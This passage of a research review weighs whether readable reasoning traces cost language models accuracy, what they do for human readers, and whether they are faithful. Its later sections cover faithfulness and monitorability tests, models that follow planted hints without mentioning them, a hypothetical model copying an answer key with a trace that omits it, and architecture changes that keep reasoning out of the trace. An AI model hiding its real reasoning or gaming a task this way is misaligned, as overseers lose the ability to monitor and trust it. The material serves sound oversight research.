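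Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash shorten training traces to comparable lengths in four ways, from trimming spare words to replacing the whole argument with a fixed template. On mathematics, student models did worse the more the rewriting changed the structure of the trace. On general knowledge and science questions, heavy rewriting worked as well as light trimming or better. Student models trained on compressed versions of long traces still wrote long traces, so training on shorter examples doesn't always make a model reason in fewer steps.

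Lost computation in this strict sense is therefore probably a minor cause. A short trace gives the model fewer forward passes, but on long problems the missing intermediate results matter more. Padding the 60-word rule-built traces in Bhambri and colleagues' experiment with dots, to match the length of R1's traces, would show how much of the gap comes from length alone.

### Lost search

A student model trained only on clean solutions has no examples of mistakes being corrected, so when it makes a mistake on a test question, it may continue without correcting it. If this explains the loss of accuracy, deleting failed attempts and checks from the training data should lower accuracy more than deleting other text, especially on problems where the first attempt usually fails.

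Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,618 correct traces from QwQ, each followed by a neat worked solution, and then repeated the training with altered copies. They measured accuracy as the average over four mathematics tests.

| Training examples | Accuracy (%) |
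|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 56.7 |
| Complete traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that end in wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the worked solution | 49.5 |

Most readers would want the worked solution, yet training on it alone left the model less accurate than no training. The harm was greatest on AIME, the hardest test, where the student trained on complete traces solved 12 of 30 problems and the one trained on worked solutions solved 4. On the easier MATH-500, the scores were 89.2% and 79.2%. Deleting the steps also shortens the examples, which could explain some of the loss, but shuffling the steps doesn't shorten them and still removed the whole benefit of training. The order of the steps evidently matters,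 while the words that signal a change of mind have little effect.

The collapse when all the digits were random is harder to interpret. If the researchers also replaced the digits in the final answers, the student may only have learned to answer with random numbers.

The common worry that students will copy mistakes in their training traces, which leads people to clean the traces, seems exaggerated. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, then trained one set of students on the 22,222 right attempts and another on the 25,778 wrong ones. On mathematics tests, the students trained on wrong attempts reached 97.7% of the accuracy of the others. One of them, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved by 21.5 points on the problems whose wrong answers it had trained on. Yu and colleagues conclude that students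 mainly learn how to work through a problem, such as by splitting it up and keeping a derivation going. However, a trace with a wrong answer can still consist mostly of correct steps. The traces may also have contained little search, because the model that wrote them had its long-reasoning mode turned off.

*Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) more directly tested the effect of deleting failed attempts. Deleting them gave student models a narrower range of approaches and removed mistakes that were corrected later in the original trace.

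Summaries can have a similar effect. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a student model trained to carry out tasks on websites by imitating a larger model. The student succeeded on 41.5% of tasks when trained with the teacher's full reasoning and 33.6% with none. Truncated reasoning was worse than none, with 31.0% success when each block was cut to 500 characters and 26.8% at 250. When the teacher had a larger thinking budget, its student succeeded on only 24.4%. The researchers suspect that this teacher did more of its reasoning outside the visible trace and wrote a more summarised trace.

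In *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?* (2025), however, removing checking steps from the training traces raised a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model's average accuracy from 57.0% to 63.0%. The model had already trained on R1's traces, so it probably knew how to check its work and benefited from doing so less often. But Lyu and colleagues found that pruning aimed at reflective steps did no better than pruning that didn't target them, which suggests that these steps aren't just clutter.

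False starts may also help a model in training but hurt its accuracy in use. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) reports that removing abandoned branches from a trace made the model's later reasoning more accurate. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) examined 6,000 AIME traces from Qwen3-8B and found that an early, isolated correction often came before a right answer, while wrong answers more often followed clusters of late corrections. A model must be able to recover from mistakes, but frequent recoveries in a trace are often a sign of trouble. *ThinkPrune* (2025) used reinforcement learning to shorten traces and found that they stayed readable with fewer self-checks, perhaps with a small loss of accuracy.

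### Poor fit

Supervised fine-tuning trains a student model to reproduce every token in the example. If the student currently gives a token probability *p*, the usual loss, −log *p*, pushes that probability up with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*. The push is therefore about ten times stronger for a token with *p* = 0.01 than for one with *p* = 0.9. A trace in an unfamiliar style contains many unlikely tokens, so much of the training may go into changing how the student writes.

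If poor fit between trace and student causes the loss in accuracy, the best kind of trace should differ from student to student. Rewriting a trace in the student's own style should also help, whether or not people find the result clearer.

Yu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by comparing the usual loss, −log *p*, with −*p*, for which the push is *p*(1 − *p*). Unlikely tokens have almost no effect under −*p*, since the push at *p* = 0.01 is about 0.01 instead of 0.99. Students learned more with −*p* when the traces were simple, and more with −log *p* when they were long and complex. One reading is that the unlikely tokens in a simple trace are mostly matters of style, while those in a complex trace include steps the student has yet to learn.

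Several recent methods start from the student's own writing. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *STOP*, pruned the student's own traces. This reduced the student's output by 19.4% to 42.4%, largely preserved accuracy, and changed the student's writing much less than pruning guided by a teacher model did. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) edits the student's attempts and uses the known answer only to repair failed ones. These methods address poor fit but don't isolate its effect, because editing an attempt changes the trace's content as well as its familiarity to the student.

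Poor fit doesn't explain the results on overlapping dates very well. R1's long monologues are presumably very unlike what a one-billion-parameter Llama model would write, yet that model gained the most from them in the tests by Bhambri and colleagues. A simple check would be to measure how probable each kind of trace was for each student before training, and see whether that predicts accuracy better than readers' ratings do.

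### One text with two jobs

In a workspace, each intermediate result has to be where the next step can use it, while an explanation has to give the reasons in a sensible order and leave out whatever turned out not to matter. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes "reasoning tokens", which carry the state of a computation from one forward pass to the next, from "reasoning text", the same string read as English. In the pencil example, the model needs the 84 to subtract 45, but a reader also needs to know that 84 is the number of pencils.

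Roytburg and colleagues point out that a trace can make sense line by line and still skip steps that only a strong model can fill in. Adding those steps would help the reader but do little for the strong model.

Brauer and colleagues found signs that writing changes how a model computes. They read the values encoded in DeepSeek V3's internal activations as it solved the equations. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. With dots in place of the working, the values were spread across the dots in the same order as in a single forward pass. A rule about what the model may write could therefore disturb the computation too.

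If the conflict between the two jobs causes the loss, a private workspace should restore accuracy even when the text for the reader stays the same. Kim and Lee's translator fits this prediction, since it avoided nearly all of the ordinary prover's loss. It kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of test problems. During training, it lost reward if it made a wrong answer unusually convincing.

The comparison also changes other things, because the translator never has to find the answer and is trained separately from the solver. Testing a single model that reasons before it writes its solution would show how much of the accuracy loss comes from having one model both find the answer and explain it clearly. Kim and Lee also didn't test the translations with human readers, so the only evidence that the translations are clear is that sample outputs became shorter and more structured.

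### Competing rewards

The remaining explanation applies only when training rewards readability. A common design adds two scores together:

reward = correctness + *λ* × readability

Correctness is 1 or 0, readability runs from 0 to 1, and *λ* sets how much readability counts. DeepSeek's training method compares the rewards within a group of attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

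Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows four attempts with *λ* = 0.5. In the middle columns, two of the answers are right. In the last two columns, the traces are just as readable, but the question is harder and all four answers are wrong.

| Readability | Answer | Reward | Advantage | Reward if all are wrong | Advantage if all are wrong |
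|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Right | 1.20 | 0.78 | 0.20 | −0.78 |
| 0.8 | Right | 1.40 | 1.16 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | Wrong | 0.45 | −0.68 | 0.45 | 1.18 |
| 0.3 | Wrong | 0.15 | −1.26 | 0.15 | −1.18 |

Both right answers to the easier question become more likely, as they should, but on the harder question the most readable wrong answer is reinforced more than any other answer in the table. Making *λ* smaller doesn't help, because when every answer is wrong, the reward is *λ* times readability, and *λ* cancels out of the top and bottom of the fraction. The last column would be the same with *λ* = 0.01.

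If only right answers were rewarded, all four wrong attempts would score zero and the model would learn nothing from them. Sullivan and Koller use this to explain why Gemma's language drifted less than Llama's, because Gemma got fewer answers right and so had less to learn from. When a readability score is added, the model learns only about style from questions where every attempt is wrong. This will lower accuracy if the most readable attempts are the ones that skip the difficult part. Giving the readability score only to right answers would remove the problem on these questions.

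If competing rewards cause the loss of accuracy, training for the same two aims separately should lessen it. Sivakumaran and colleagues found that separate training reduced accuracy much less than their combined reward did. The second stage of separate training trained the model only on the tokens of the final answer, so it put no direct pressure on the trace.

Their combined reward may have made the conflict worse by giving agreement more weight than correctness. With three listeners and three cut-off points, agreement could add up to 9 to the reward, while a right answer added only 3. A wrong answer that every listener reproduced at every cut-off would therefore earn 9, more than the 8 for a right answer with five matches. Kirchner and colleagues' main reward had a similar flaw.

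Two rewards don't always conflict. *TRACE* (2026) describes a score for how well a trace is built as an argument. Adding it to rewards for accuracy and length raised accuracy from 77.86% to 84.69% on one test and from 57.93% to 59.90% on another. A readability reward probably does little harm if the qualities it favours are also common in traces that reach correct answers.

### Traces that belong to another maze

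All five explanations allow that a trace's content may help the model find the answer. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mazes, where a program can check every step. It comes from the same Arizona State University group as the experiments on overlapping dates.

Each maze is a 30 × 30 grid with a start, a goal and walls. A standard search method called A-star finds a shortest path by exploring the most promising cells first. The researchers recorded each search as a trace that lists every cell A-star discovers or finishes with, the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance left. They then trained Transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models were trained on correct traces, some on traces swapped at random between mazes, and some on only the solutions. Every path in the training data was correct.

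The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test mazes in which the model found a legal path to the goal. The training mazes came either from Wilson's algorithm, which makes branching corridors without loops, or from a method that scatters walls at random. "Drunkard's walk" mazes look like caves.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Solutions only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
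| Wilson | Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Wilson | Long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Wilson | Drunkard's walk | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Random walls | | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Random walls | Drunkard's walk | | 62.1 | 95.4 |
| Random walls | Wilson | | 40.8 | 45.8 |

Models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they usually matched or beat the models trained on correct traces. The Wilson model trained on correct traces followed the search method closely on familiar mazes, where 97.7% of its correct paths came with a fully valid trace. On mazes that needed a longer search than any in training, a similar model trained on fewer examples found a path in 16.2% of cases, and about half of those had a valid trace.

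Further reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers, raised the random-walls model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its right paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Something similar can happen when traces are in ordinary language. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports that small medical models trained on a larger model's traces answered more questions correctly but made more errors in every type of reasoning step, with increases of 15.6 to 20.4 points for most types.

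A trace about the wrong maze may help by working as filler, which gives the model thousands of extra forward passes in which to find the path. Training on traces may also teach the model general facts about grids and walls. Training a model on dots instead of traces would help to distinguish these two explanations. Correct traces also have a disadvantage, because a model that relies on them has to carry out a long calculation in which one error can lead it to the wrong path.

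Valmeekam and colleagues found that accuracy was high when all the traces were correct or all were swapped, and lowest when the two were mixed. They conclude that consistent traces matter more than meaningful ones. Mixing probably lowers accuracy because it makes it harder for a model to learn either to use its trace or to ignore it.

This experiment shows that traces don't have to be relevant to be useful. It is weaker evidence about readability, because few people would call a list of hundreds of search operations readable, even a correct one. It is also somewhat at odds with the results of Li and colleagues, whose student model lost its whole benefit when the steps were out of order. The maze models started with no knowledge of language, and every maze was the same kind of problem. A pretrained model solving varied mathematics problems may depend much more on its trace's content, although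 Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar maze results after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B.

### Should anyone call it thinking?

The same group draws a wider conclusion in *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The paper argues that researchers should stop calling these tokens "reasoning" or "thinking". The names suggest that a trace works like a person's notes, which encourages people to trust it and to work on making it look more human.

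One of their examples is the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in R1's traces. A person who says "aha" has usually just had an idea, but they argue that when a model writes it, the only change before the next forward pass is one more token in the text. They also object to treating a trace's length as a measure of effort. A model trained on complicated mazes failed on an empty grid, where the search is trivial, and often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

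In place of thinking, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest, as a speculation, that a trace is an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely. For a task *T* and an addition *PA*, this means:

*P*(right answer | *T* + *PA*) > *P*(right answer | *T*)

Nothing in this requires *PA* to make sense to people. The paper therefore advises developers to optimise traces for accuracy alone and to check the solutions themselves. It cites R1, the successor to R1-Zero, as a warning, saying that training on readable traces made R1 less accurate. That example is weak, since DeepSeek blamed the early drop on a small training set and the finished R1 beat R1-Zero on AIME.

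The best reply is that text added to the prompt can help because of its content. Korbak and colleagues argue that long calculations have to pass through the text. If so, a model that has learned from human writing will most easily store the number 84 as "84", whether or not we call that thinking. Measurements by Brauer and colleagues support this for simple equations, where the written values matched those the model had just computed. *State over Tokens* takes the middle position that the tokens carry the computation but their English meaning may be a poor guide to it.

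The results of Li and colleagues give some support to both sides. Removing words like "wait" made little difference, so the phrases that sound most like thinking may not do much. But shuffling the steps removed the benefit, so the benefit didn't come only from which tokens the trace contained. Kambhampati and colleagues are right that a human-sounding trace is weak evidence of human-like reasoning. But their maze results don't show that the traces of large language models are meaningless, and they accept that people may sometimes be able to interpret such traces.

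### Which explanation fits which change

The explanations apply to different ways of making a trace readable, and several can apply to the same change. The last column gives an experiment that would help confirm each match.

| Change | Most likely cause of lost accuracy | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Training on summaries or clean solutions | Lost search, with some lost computation | Rewrite the full trace clearly and keep every false start |
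| Training on a fixed template | Missing intermediate results, and perhaps poor fit | Add the missing results in the order the student needs them |
| Having another model rewrite the traces | Poor fit, if the content is unchanged | Compare students that find the new style more and less familiar |
| Requiring the model to solve and explain in one text | Two jobs | Let the same model reason privately first |
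| Adding a readability score to the reward | Competing rewards | Give the score only to right answers |

Restricting the language of a trace is the hardest case to classify. Poor fit is the closest explanation, because models lost the most accuracy in languages they would not otherwise have used. DeepSeek's language reward required only a small change in how the model already wrote, and it reduced accuracy only slightly.

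## Do readable traces help the people who read them?

A loss of accuracy might be worth it if readable traces helped people enough. A trace could make people feel that they understand the answer, help them catch errors, or help them make better decisions than they would with the answer alone. Studies often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another. In user studies so far, traces have usually raised trust, but their effects on error-catching and decisions depend on the task and on how the reasoning is presented.

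### More trust, no better answers

Fernandes and colleagues had people in the United States solve ten logic questions modeled on the LSAT, the law school entrance test, with an AI chat window beside the questions. One group saw only the model's answer. Another saw its full reasoning trace and then had to press a button to see the answer. A third saw a short summary of the reasoning and the answer together. The model answered half the questions correctly.

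| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Questions they got right (of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Questions they thought they got right | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

Both summaries and full traces raised trust, but summaries didn't improve scores and full traces lowered them. People in all three groups overestimated their scores, by 1.7 to 2.4 questions on average, and their estimates barely correlated with their actual scores. Overestimation was more closely related to how interesting people found the interaction than to how much they trusted the AI.

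Comparing summaries with answers alone is cleaner because both groups used GPT-5. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full traces, so the full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. That model got the same number of questions right as GPT-5, but its reasoning may have differed in more than length. The button was another difference between the groups, so the lower scores can't be attributed to long traces alone.

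People's comments suggest that full traces could have lowered scores by making people rely more on the model. About 35% of the full-trace group said they relied mainly on the model, compared with 28% of the summary group. Anyone who always followed a model that was right half the time would score 5, so relying on it more would bring scores down towards 5.

### Finding a planted error

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested error-catching more directly. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reasoning in six formats, then planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty people each looked at all six versions of one problem and picked the faulty step if they thought there was one. They also rated the formats on a different problem and chose an overall favourite.

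| Format | Errors located (%) | False alarms (%) | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) | Favourite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step trace | 95.5 | 7.7 | 4.12 | 22 |
| Subproblems solved in order | 90.5 | 20.8 | 3.28 | 22 |
| Trace chosen by majority vote | 73.2 | 12.5 | 3.61 | 0 |
| Direct answer | 60.0 | 12.5 | 3.66 | 6 |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1 | 19.2 | 3.62 | 26 |
| General template, then solution | 52.2 | 17.4 | 3.08 | 14 |

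People located nearly every error in the plain traces, so these results don't show that traces fail to help people evaluate answers. But the most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was one of the worst for finding errors.

These percentages come from small samples. Each person judged each format once, and the false-alarm rates for the plain trace and the plan are consistent with 2 mistakes in 26 and 5 in 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in errors located is much larger, but the main text reports no significance tests for it. The mix of problems also differed between formats, because the researchers planted errors in the factual questions for only two formats.

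### What an interactive layout changes

In Lim and colleagues' study, each format was a different text, written in response to a different prompt. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, kept the steps the same and changed how people saw them. They had 125 university students each check ten solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, with no time limit. The students had to say whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

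One group read plain text. The other three used interactive versions. In all three, a panel on the left kept the problem and a list of its quantities in view, each quantity had its own colour wherever it appeared, and buttons let the reader move through the reasoning.

The three versions showed the steps as highlighted text, simplified code, or a graph. In the graph, lines connect each result to the quantities used to calculate it. For the pencil problem, 7 and 12 would lead to 84, and 84 and 45 would lead to 39. If the graph showed 74 instead of 84, the reader could see at once which two numbers to multiply to check it.

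| | Plain text | Highlighted text | Code | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly (%) | 73.5 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
| Wrong step identified (%) | 66.1 | 79.3 | 80.1 | 85.2 |
| Seconds per question | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

The 19-point gain in identifying the wrong step is the best evidence that the graph helped. The first row is harder to interpret because nine of the ten solutions contained an error. Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the graph group, so a higher score could partly mean that readers were more suspicious. Each person also saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about how often readers mistook correct solutions for wrong ones.

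The differences in time between pairs of formats were not statistically significant. The times varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 41 seconds for both the plain text and the graph. The paper gives the same overall test statistic, 13.12, for all three measures, which is probably a copying error.

The study doesn't show which feature made the difference. The three interactive versions didn't differ significantly from one another, so the panel and colours they shared may have mattered more than the graph. None of these features required the model to reason differently, because the researchers used a language model to convert existing solutions. Those solutions had only four to seven steps, and a graph of a trace that runs for pages might be much harder to use.

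### When readers can't check the work

University students can easily check grade-school mathematics. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used problems that participants probably couldn't solve. High school graduates saw DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were 25 participants per format.

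| What people saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Judgements correct (%) | Rated helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 | |
| R1's trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 56.5 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 | 64.0 |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 83.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 | 72.4 |

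In a study by Palod and colleagues, reading the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points compared with seeing only the answer, and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These results don't quite support their conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. That conclusion fits the one-sided explanation better, which raised acceptance of both. Showing arguments for and against an answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most. Each acceptance rate rests on only about 100 judgements, so many of the differences between formats could be due to chance.

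Even with a trace, these readers were wrong about 40% of the time. If their acceptance rates stayed the same with a better model, they would do better to accept every answer once the model was right more than about 65% of the time. That threshold is only a rough guide, because people would probably trust a better model more. But it suggests that readers who can't check the work are unlikely to make up for a large loss in the model's accuracy.

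### Deciding with the model's help

The strongest evidence that explanations can improve decisions comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty university students received ten LSAT questions along with ChatGPT's answers, six of which were correct. Students who saw only the answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw the model's explanations scored 72.5%. Students given explanations written by human experts scored 55.5%.

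The model's explanations helped students both when it was right and when it was wrong. Students agreed with its right answers 89.2% of the time with explanations and 62.5% without them. When the model was wrong, they found the right answer themselves 47.5% of the time with explanations and 27.5% without them.

It isn't clear why explanations helped so much here when summaries made no difference in Fernandes and colleagues' study, which used similar questions. These students may have had more room to improve, since the answer-only group scored below the model's own 60%. They were recruited from university mailing lists in a study run from Israel, and nobody tested their English. An explanation may have helped some of them understand the question. By contrast, 93% of the participants in the American study were native English speakers. Cohen and colleagues' study also had small groups of 20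 students each.

The benefit didn't extend to visual puzzles, where people had to work out the missing shape in a pattern. In a separate test with 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the model's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw an explanation, which was either written text or a heatmap of the image. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

A trace can also lead people to give too little weight to their own knowledge. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people make each simulated hiring decision twice, first alone and then after seeing an AI's recommendation. Halfway through, the researchers began giving participants a rating of each candidate's personality and told them that the AI didn't have it.

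| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the extra rating (%) | 88.7 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Agreement with the AI, with the extra rating (%) | 77.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| Accuracy gained from the extra rating (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People who saw reasoning stayed closer to the AI's recommendation even when they had useful information that it lacked, and they gained less from that information. But their final decisions weren't necessarily worse. Seeing reasoning had made them slightly more accurate in the first half, when following the AI was usually sensible, so they had less room to improve in the second.

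### What a readability rating predicts

The 100 participants in Bhambri and colleagues' study reported whether they felt they understood the traces, which a readability rating measures almost directly. Palod and colleagues' readers accepted R1's answer 86.7% of the time when they found its trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't, but they judged the answer correctly less often when they found the trace helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). They rated the trace after judging the answer, so accepting the answer may have made the trace seem more helpful.

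A trace that increases trust could also discourage checking. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports an experiment on AI-assisted fact-checking in which people who trusted the AI more followed its advice more often (correlation 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (−0.29).

Ratings are an uncertain guide to how well people catch errors. In Lim and colleagues' results, the format that people found easiest to understand was also the best for locating errors. Across the six formats, easier ones tended to have fewer false alarms (correlation about −0.8), but six formats are too few to rule out chance. The list of subproblems ranked fifth for ease of understanding but second for errors located. In Zhou and colleagues' study, students rated the graph highest for understanding and for finding errors. They rated the highlighted text lower, although it also led to significantly more correct judgements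 than plain text. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how accurately people judged the prover's solutions.

Ratings don't reliably predict better decisions either. Fernandes and colleagues' participants rated full traces at least as useful as summaries (78.6 and 75.1 out of 100, not a significant difference) but scored lower with full traces. On Cohen and colleagues' LSAT questions, the explanations with the highest ratings did improve decisions most. In their larger study, 100 people solving visual puzzles gave the highest ratings to a display of the model's probabilities, which didn't improve accuracy significantly over showing the answer alone.

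Researchers can test readers' understanding instead of asking them to rate it. *ReTrace* (2025) describes a study of interactive displays in which readers had to summarise the model's main strategy and find the step where it became confident in its answer. To find out whether readability is worth a loss of accuracy, researchers would also need to compare how often two groups decide correctly, one using a more readable model and the other using a less readable but more accurate one. The decision experiments described here didn't make that comparison, because they kept the model's accuracy the same, or nearly the same, across formats.

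## Does a clear trace show how the model reached its answer?

In the user studies, people mostly read traces to judge answers. Clear writing is no evidence that a trace shows how the model reached its answer, even when it looks like an account of that process. In the pencil example, models A and B wrote the same clear trace, but only model A used it. Nobody can tell the two models apart by reading the trace, so researchers test faithfulness by changing the trace or the question and seeing how the answer changes. Their results complicate the trade-off with accuracy, because a clear trace may reduce accuracy least when it shows little about the model's reasoning.

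### Testing for faithfulness

One way to test whether a model relies on its trace is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a 2023 paper from Anthropic, Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut traces short, added mistakes, reworded them or replaced them with filler. If the answer stays the same after a cut, the model probably didn't need the missing part. These early models relied heavily on the trace for some tasks and barely used it for others, and larger models tended to rely on it less. Rewording the traces made little difference, so the exact wording apparently carried no hidden information. If that is still true of reasoning models, rewriting their traces in plain language should barely reduce their accuracy.

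A finer version of the test cuts the trace at many points and has the model finish it several times from each. If the model reaches the right answer 20% of the time when it continues after line 6 and 90% of the time after line 7, line 7 contributed most to reaching the answer. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to competition mathematics to find which parts of a trace contribute to the answer.

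These tests can mislead, as with the pencil example and Jose's cuts to garbled traces. A model may correct a planted mistake, or it may do badly only because it isn't used to partial traces.

Researchers also test traces by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful trace should mention it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, though both models are now nearly two years old.

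OpenAI's *Monitoring monitorability* includes tests of this kind, in which an observer, usually another model, has to detect from the trace what the change to the input did. The score is:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

An observer that catches 90% of the affected answers and clears 80% of the others scores 0.72. An observer that flags every answer scores 0 because it clears none of the unaffected ones.

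Mirrored questions can test whether a trace shows how the model reached its answer, without adding a hint to the prompt. For example, we could ask a model whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine and, in a separate conversation, whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube. If it answers yes both times and gives a plausible argument each time, one of the arguments is wrong. If it does this across many pairs, it probably leans towards "yes" and finds the argument afterwards. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) found such contradictions in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on.

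Claude 3.7 Sonnet did almost perfectly on mirrored questions and badly on hints. Mirrored questions can expose an unfaithful trace only when the model contradicts itself, and a model that settles on the same answer before writing each time never will. A high score on them therefore doesn't establish that the model's traces are faithful.

### When a clear trace costs nothing

The tests also differ in whether the model needs to write out its reasoning. A long calculation may be impossible without written steps, but following a hint takes no calculation, so the model can do it without mentioning the hint. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) explains that a trace may be informative either because the model needs to write out its reasoning to solve the task or because it tends to disclose its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. METR (2025),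 an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes Google DeepMind research in which traces were more faithful when the task required them.

This distinction leads to an argument about the legibility tax:

| | The model needs its trace | The model doesn't need its trace |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on the wording | May lower accuracy, because it disturbs the text the model works from | Costs little or nothing |
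| What a clear trace reveals | At least some of the results the model used | Only what the model tends to disclose |

If the argument is right, a study may find no loss of accuracy because the model hardly needs its trace to do the task. The image-preference model that Gambashidze and colleagues trained is a likely example. It lost no accuracy, but its answers had depended little on its traces to begin with, so pressure to make the traces readable could do little to reduce its accuracy. That also leaves little reason to believe that the traces explained its choices.

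The argument is somewhat too simple, because a model can need to write out its steps without needing to word them oddly. Most of the larger accuracy losses described so far came from missing steps, unfamiliar languages or badly designed rewards, and it isn't clear that plain wording caused any of them.

A decorative trace, one the model doesn't need to reach its answer, can still be informative if the model tends to disclose how it reached that answer. But it is weaker evidence, because the task doesn't require the model to disclose this and further training could remove the tendency.

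A model may also need to write out some parts of its reasoning but not others. Suppose someone attaches an answer key to a long problem. The model might need written steps to solve the problem but not to decide to copy the key. Cutting steps from the trace of an honest attempt would then show that they matter, but if the model copied the key on another attempt, its trace could still omit the copying.

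### Doing more without a trace

The share of tasks that need a trace is probably shrinking. The link that OpenAI found in November 2026 between better text prediction and reasoning without a trace is based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Good prediction sometimes requires unwritten reasoning, which is one plausible reason for the link. For example, a textbook may print the answer to a sum without the working, so a model that can do the sum in one forward pass will predict the next token better.

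draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for this link and argues that every leading company should publish how its models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without a trace. The link is a correlation, and models with different perplexities differ in other ways too. But if it is causal, it will be hard to avoid, because predicting text better is the whole aim of a base model's training.

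OpenAI also found that some changes to a model's architecture improve reasoning without a trace. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that had improved Astra's performance would also make less of the model's thinking visible. The technique is reportedly recurrent depth, in which a model runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes the next token.

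Recurrent depth would weaken the argument that long reasoning has to pass through the text, because each extra loop lets the model carry out more dependent steps before it writes anything. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company is committed to keeping its models' traces interpretable. This doesn't fully answer the concern, because a trace can stay easy to interpret while containing less of the reasoning.

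These changes should make the legibility tax look smaller. A model that relies less on its trace has less accuracy to lose when developers make the trace more readable, so a study of newer models could find that readability no longer reduces accuracy. The trace would also have become less informative about how the model reached its answer, and researchers couldn't detect that from accuracy figures alone.

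The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### How well models can control their traces

If a model relies on its trace to reach its answer, the trace should be hard for it to change on request. Researchers call the ability to make such changes controllability, and measure it by testing whether the model follows instructions about how to reason.

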